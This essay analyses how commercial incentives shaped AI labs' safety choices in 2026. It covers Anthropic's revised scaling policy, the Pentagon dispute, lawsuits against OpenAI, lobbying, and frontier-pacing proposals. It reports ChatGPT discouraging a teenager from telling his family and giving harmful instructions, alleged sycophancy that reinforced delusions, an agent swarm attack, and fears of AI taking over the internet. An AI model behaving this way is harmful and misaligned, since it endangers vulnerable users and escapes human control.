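A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic gave up little revenue by not showing ads. OpenAI earns $3 billion a year from advertising and has 1.2 billion weekly users, which comes to about $2.50 per user. If Anthropic had 100 million users who might see ads, an invented number, the same rate would bring in $250 million a year, less than half a percent of its revenue at the rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026. A company that depended on free users would have given up much more.

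The promise is still useful, because anyone can check it by opening Claude, and breaking it would embarrass the company. But it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if caution were expensive. Charging per token also creates an incentive, since Anthropic earns more when Claude uses more tokens on a task, as long as the customer doesn't switch to a cheaper model.

### The families' lawsuits

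In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that ChatGPT had sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions and finally gave him practical instructions. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, so the update cannot explain most of these cases.

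The Raines allege in their complaint that in May 2024 OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch the model a day before a Google event. They also allege that OpenAI deliberately designed the product to make users emotionally dependent. If the first allegation is true, the launch was a real case of the choice in the worked example, between more testing and getting ahead of a competitor.

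In its court response, OpenAI denied that it had caused Raine's death. It said he had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had already acknowledged that those safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That admission weakens its defence, because the people who talk to the chatbot longest are also the ones who raise its usage figures.

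### The states' lawsuits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Altman personally as a defendant. The state accused the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It also alleged that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction, according to Action News Jax (2026).

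Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). They also accuse it of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). California's suit of November 16 also alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety, but it concerns the Hugging Face attack and other security failures.

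These are one side's claims, and elected attorneys general gain publicity from suing a famous company. They may also have seen few internal documents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The public learned of the return-rate measure and the Code Orange memo from employees who spoke to journalists, before any state had sued. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that several states are jointly examining whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use, and more may emerge from that inquiry.

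In response to the October suits, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that states should make rules for the whole industry. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. Fortune noted that the states' allegations may all concern events before that launch. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

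Lawsuits can change how a company weighs a release by making it pay for more of the harm it causes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to young users of its social media platforms. A settlement of that size would equal six years of OpenAI's advertising revenue at its December rate.

Lawsuits can also discourage candour. New York's attorney general has demanded documents from OpenAI about sycophancy. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney, connects this demand to the April 2025 update and to OpenAI's own analysis of what went wrong. That analysis helped the public understand the mistake, but opponents may now use it against the company in court, so OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to want the next one to be shorter.

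## Two limits Anthropic set itself: one loosened, one kept

In *Claude's constitution* (2026), the document Anthropic uses to train its AI model's character and values, the company says a wiser civilisation would develop advanced AI with less commercial pressure. It calls Claude central to its commercial success, "which, in turn, is central to our mission", because commercial success lets the company study frontier models and gives it more influence. Anthropic also says it must be willing to give up commercial success when the mission requires it.

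Anthropic assumes here, as in its general case for competing at the frontier, that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does and that safety-focused developers should be among those building it. This argument supports earning more in almost any situation, so a great deal depends on whether the company is willing to stop.

Outsiders can check specific limits more easily than a general willingness to give up revenue, and Anthropic had set itself two limits that could cost it money. It had promised in its safety framework to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell short, and its contracts barred the American military from two uses of Claude. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped most of the promise to stop but refused to give up the limits on military use.

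### The promise to stop

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was built on if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter protections against misuse and theft, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not have the next level ready in time. The last version before the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

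The promise had exceptions. Anthropic could revise the policy, and it could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent protections. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

The policy did change what the company built. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level, which includes classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. But in the same month Anthropic narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could steal one and that they did not significantly affect the risk.

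### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even state-backed groups would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, monitor its AI development closely, test Claude's behaviour and publish reports, but it does not guarantee that these steps will make such a model safe.

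An appendix sets out when the company must act because of what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
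| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, delaying as needed |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

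A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

In a close race with even one careless competitor, nothing in the table requires Anthropic to delay. Yet caution is most likely to fail in such a race, as in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The old exception applied once a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards, but the new policy allows Anthropic to pass one before any competitor does.

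Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve.

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals against which it will grade itself. By April 2 it had met two of those goals, launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making a model secure, and Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

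### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Gan's race model supports part of the argument, but in that model a lab that slows down alone still achieves something.

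Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests had not clearly established how dangerous its models were. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards growth and competitiveness. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels, since the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

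Karnofsky (2026) made a different argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. Staff therefore knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

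Such pressure could have affected the test results. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In the earlier worked example, a new model adds $3.4 billion in revenue a quarter. If one reading of an ambiguous test means a year's pause and the other means no pause, choosing the first costs the company $13.6 billion in revenue.

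A company can relieve this pressure by removing the consequence, as Anthropic mostly did, or by letting someone without a stake make the judgement. Removing the consequence makes it easier to report a danger honestly, but then no one has to stop when a danger is reported. The second option would keep the rule and reduce the conflict of interest.

Anthropic took a small step towards the second solution. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer comment on it publicly, but the reviewer cannot block a release. Karnofsky explains that few organisations are both expert and independent enough, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do harm because the company could not easily argue in public about secret details. These practical difficulties do not make Anthropic's own staff better placed to judge impartially. Karnofsky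 himself has a conflict of interest, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

### Whether the promise was ever a constraint

Some critics concluded that the promise had never limited Anthropic, because the company dropped it just as keeping it was about to become expensive. On this view, Anthropic got the benefits of looking constrained, such as easier recruitment and more patience from people worried about AI, without the expense of keeping the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the company's promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between labs and governments harder.

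Anthropic's employees had encouraged this reliance. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in reply to Karnofsky that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later answered Jacob Coxon, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Habryka had predicted that Anthropic would weaken its future security requirements before it had to meet them.

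Karnofsky replies that he never meant such policies to produce a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on protections, and to give regulators tested practices to adopt. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving a stronger impression. He also argues that a rigid rule can force a company to spend heavily on the wrong protection, and that people should judge a revision on its merits. The change took about a year of effort, so he rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes.

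The two sides partly agree. Habryka thinks the old promise was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should still be held accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it broke the rule.

Karnofsky's best evidence is the classifiers, which show that the policy constrained Anthropic when the cost was moderate. The company says it introduced its third level of safeguards at "reasonable costs". But the critics are largely right about the promise to pause, because Anthropic dropped the promise before having to bear its cost. Anthropic was fairly candid about the change. It announced it in advance and admitted that higher levels of safeguards might be too expensive, though it did not estimate what a pause would cost.

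The revision also affects how far others can enforce the policy. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with California's SB 53. If the law's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks covers only that document, Anthropic could violate the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence that followed, drawn from a court opinion:

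- In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by February 27.
- On February 26 Anthropic refused.

The shared date was probably a coincidence, as Karnofsky had been pushing for the policy change for about a year.

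The two sides' terms differed only where the law allows something that Anthropic would forbid. If the law lets an agency buy location records from a data broker, for example, the Pentagon's term would allow the agency to use Claude to build profiles of millions of Americans from those records, which Anthropic's terms would prohibit.

On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business, and designated it a supply chain risk to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Claude.

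Supporters of the designation argue that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces serious uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Anthropic's lawyer replied in court that the Pentagon could simply buy another product (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

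Thayer's concern is a good reason for the military to change suppliers, since commanders need to know what a system will do, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its civilian work.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation and the wider government ban on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic, finding the designation "illegal and baseless" and calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

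On September 25 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one against Anthropic on the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing authorised national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

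On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20.

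A victory might come too late to win back the military's business. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### What the refusal cost

The contract is the easiest loss to measure. Its full value, $200 million, was about 14 percent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue when the company signed it. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in little more than a day. It lost less than the full $200 million because it had already done some of the work.

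The ban on dealing with defence contractors threatened far more. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, also launches satellites for the military, and the large cloud companies sell to the Pentagon too. A strict ban could have cut Anthropic off from much of its computing, and customers who feared for their own defence contracts could have left. If those customers had brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue (an invented share), it would have lost $1.7 billion a quarter at the later revenue rate, more than eight times the value of the Pentagon contract.

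Most of this did not happen, partly because Lin blocked the wider ban within four weeks. The Washington court refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the court considered the financial risk relatively contained. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court also thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm".

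Anthropic also gained goodwill. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the day after the ban, though free downloads bring in little money directly. The company's revenue kept growing rapidly despite the dispute. But better models could explain that growth, so it doesn't show whether the refusal gained or lost Anthropic customers overall.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the ban. It accepted the wording Anthropic had refused, which allowed use for all lawful purposes. It said it had three limits of its own, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

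OpenAI defended the deal as safer than earlier agreements for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It said its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety filters, and employees with security clearance would stay involved. It also said the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Critics objected that the published clause on weapons ruled out only what law or Pentagon policy already prohibited. Altman soon admitted that the announcement was rushed and looked opportunistic. The company then added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

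The two companies therefore named much the same forbidden uses but differed over who would settle a doubtful case. Anthropic wanted its own contractual bans to apply even where the law was permissive, while OpenAI relied more on existing law and on technical control over its models. Technical control could be the stronger protection, because a filter can block a use that a contract only prohibits. But outsiders cannot inspect the filters on a classified system, and OpenAI published only parts of the contract.

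By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### Why one limit held

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise to stop was that others would go ahead anyway. The same was true of the Pentagon contract, since the military could turn to competitors and did. If that argument had been enough, Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms too and claimed it would do more good from inside.

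A moral distinction might explain the difference. Many people think they should not take part in mass surveillance even if someone else would do it instead, whereas pausing is mainly a way to reduce a danger that many companies create together. But a company that builds a model it believes could cause a catastrophe is also taking part in something dangerous. Mowshowitz notes a similar objection, that a decent person would not impose such a risk on everyone, whatever competitors did.

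Cost explains more, but not everything. In the worked example, a year's pause loses $13.6 billion, 68 times the value of the Pentagon contract. Anthropic would also have to maintain a pause through months of pressure from investors, suppliers and staff, while the refusal took a single decision. But Amodei acknowledged the threat of a supply chain designation when he refused, so the company knew it was risking much more than one contract. It may have expected the courts to limit the damage, as they partly did.

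The limits on military use were also clearer. Anthropic could say exactly which uses it would not allow, and the Pentagon's demand clearly meant removing those limits. The promise to stop depended on whether a model had crossed a threshold that even the model's testers found hard to identify. A company under commercial pressure can reinterpret a vague limit more easily than a clear one, and critics will find it harder to prove that it has.

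Anthropic refused a demand it faced that week, but its promise to stop concerned a future decision, which its leaders could still revise once they knew what they would have to give up. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for standing up to the Pentagon, and puts more hope in a stand a lab takes now than in one it promises to take later. He expects the company to use its competitors' conduct as an excuse to keep going almost regardless of risk, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a significant sacrifice to pause for an extended period.

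## What companies told the public about regulation, and what they lobbied for

Anthropic justified dropping its promise to stop by arguing that one company cannot hold back while others continue. A lab that believes this should welcome a law that binds all of them, so its response to actual bills is evidence of whether it does. Outsiders can also see lobbying better than most decisions inside a lab, because companies send legislators signed letters and many American political funds must name their donors.

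### A licence in Washington, a bill in California

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety rules. He also asked for lighter treatment of smaller companies. Congress did not create the agency.

California came closer to passing a binding rule. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. In its final form, it required their developers to:

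- write and follow a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- leave whistleblowers unpunished

On August 21, 2024, a week before the final votes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that Congress should handle national security risks. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving away.

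Kwon's preference for federal rules had a better basis, since a company following different rules in many states spends more on lawyers for little extra safety. But Congress had passed no such rules in the 15 months since Altman's testimony. OpenAI was opposing a mild rule that could have become law within weeks while supporting a stricter one that nobody was about to adopt. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former employees who had signed the right-to-warn letter, made much the same complaint.

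Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to sue only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, instead of penalising weak precautions in advance. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, and asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. The legislature made several of these changes. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain.

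Anthropic said it wanted the amendments because detailed rules could lock in the wrong precautions while the science was still new. The amendments also reduced what the state could demand of Anthropic before anyone was hurt, so they served its commercial interest whether or not it was sincere.

Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed new duties for it, but the bill would also have covered his own company, xAI.

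Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, partly because it singled out large models when smaller ones could also be dangerous.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. His proposal would have avoided duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let companies satisfy a state law by signing a voluntary agreement.

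New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to SB 53, with no such ban and a maximum fine of $3 million, and signed it in December. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it while calling for a federal law. Outsiders can learn less from their support than they could have from support for SB 1047, because leading labs already published much of what the new laws required.

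The companies disagreed more sharply over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that labs working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI rules. Google also asked Washington to override state rules for frontier models. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

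Amodei took a similar position in November 2026. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. These positions would be expensive for Anthropic if politicians adopted them. A large AI company would ordinarily prefer one national rule that also shielded it from liability.

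### Money for elections

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who favour light, national rules for AI. The fund said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is a major backer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to the fund's federal filings. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

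Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and has described his political giving as a way to serve OpenAI's mission. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion when he testified in Musk's lawsuit, so he would recoup the donation if it raised the company's value by about 0.08%.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the gift voluntarily, since the group does not have to name its donors. The gift was small relative to Anthropic's income, as the company took in that much in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate, but it does show that Anthropic wants the law to move towards such safeguards. The rules the group favours would impose duties on Anthropic, but they could still help it if they burdened competitors more.

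### The call to slow down together

On September 12, 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

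His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where competition law would otherwise forbid such an agreement.
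- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the easiest international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI hardest of all.

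Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He openly named "commercial incentives" as a cause of a race to the bottom, and was equally open that the coordination he proposed was meant to give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The other labs answered quickly. Within nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman had told staff a day earlier that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside its competitors, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

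Their answers differed in substance. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details still needed work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects these responses and reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI made specific commitments.

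On one point, Altman then went a little further than Amodei, who had asked for an exemption from competition law so that labs could coordinate safely. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. He said it now prepared "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expected to increase capability significantly (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. He acknowledged that putting more effort into safety would have a cost (Deccan Chronicle (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). On September 23 he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

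### What a conditional promise costs

Much of this amounts to a promise to slow down if other companies do, and such a promise can be sincere. In the earlier example of a two-month delay, a competitor's launch made waiting too expensive even for a company that expected to pay for all the damage.

If a rule made the competitor wait as well, a company that expected to bear more than about 23 percent of the harm would accept the delay, even though it would refuse to wait alone. Such a company can reasonably keep racing while asking for a law to stop the race.

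A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would be worse off under the rule. But it could still make the same conditional promise if it was confident that a competitor or the government would refuse. The promise is therefore cheap talk, a statement that has no consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true. OpenAI's support for federal licensing in 2023 had the same weakness, since Congress was not about to create a licensing system.

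A company can make a conditional promise more binding by adding details. It could sign an agreement to slow down that takes effect automatically once named competitors sign, with a measurable limit, a start date and an inspector. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a similar standard for companies' answers about who controls AI development. Musk's three-word endorsement has none of the things they ask for: a person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that others can measure, and a previously used or tested power to stop.

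### What the labs did without waiting

As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus, the company committed on its own only to the embedded evaluators. In his reading, Anthropic also makes self-improving AI central to its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei wants to slow down this process of self-improvement.

Anthropic has since done somewhat more on its own than the prospectus promised. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a waiting period in which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment.

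The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objected in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this was far too little. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude came before people lost control of AI, waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days, while the waiting periods that Amodei wants from everyone would gain 360 to 540 days. He argued that a company on course to destroy the world should delay regardless of what its competitors do.

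The 14-day wait also harms Anthropic's business less than an ordinary delay would, because it restricts only research on future models. The company can still sell the new model, so it loses some speed against competitors but not necessarily any immediate revenue.

The second, more expensive measure was a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay in releasing the model in the worked example would cost its developer about $1.6 billion in revenue. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems,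 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The delay is better evidence than the essays, although outsiders cannot tell when the model would otherwise have been ready. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. If the company had already decided on it at the time of the offering, buyers had good reason to want to know.

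OpenAI also reported a sacrifice. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) noted that their essay named no outside verifier. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run in late August, so either this was a new pause or the company dated an earlier one imprecisely. An inspector with access to its training records could quickly determine which.

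Anthropic has let outsiders look at more of its research, but it still controls much of what they can publish. In November 2026, the testing group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason when companies are racing to develop AI, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also redact this evidence.

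### A shared limit, and how to measure it

A conditional agreement needs a measure that every lab can use. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of text after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

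The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's private code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, and around that point the models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expected further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his proposal that labs agree not to pass a first limit until they have met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

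Davidmanheim pointed out that the companies' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second would seem close to a limit of 0.70 and the first far from it.

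Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss curve and welcomed the proposal, but pointed out that loss measures only pretraining. Labs also make models more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone could push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

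Independent researchers Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They thought a limit on perplexity would be useful but worse than other ways to slow development, partly because labs could game it. For example, a lab could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity score would understate its abilities.

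Kaplan's objections are sound, but they also leave Anthropic unconstrained for now, because nobody has agreed how to measure the limit. He proposed putting evaluators inside the labs, which would help solve this problem, and Anthropic already has some. Both companies also published figures that labs usually keep from competitors, so the exchange is more than public relations, though it has not yet limited anyone's training.

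### Regulatory capture or a real wish for rules

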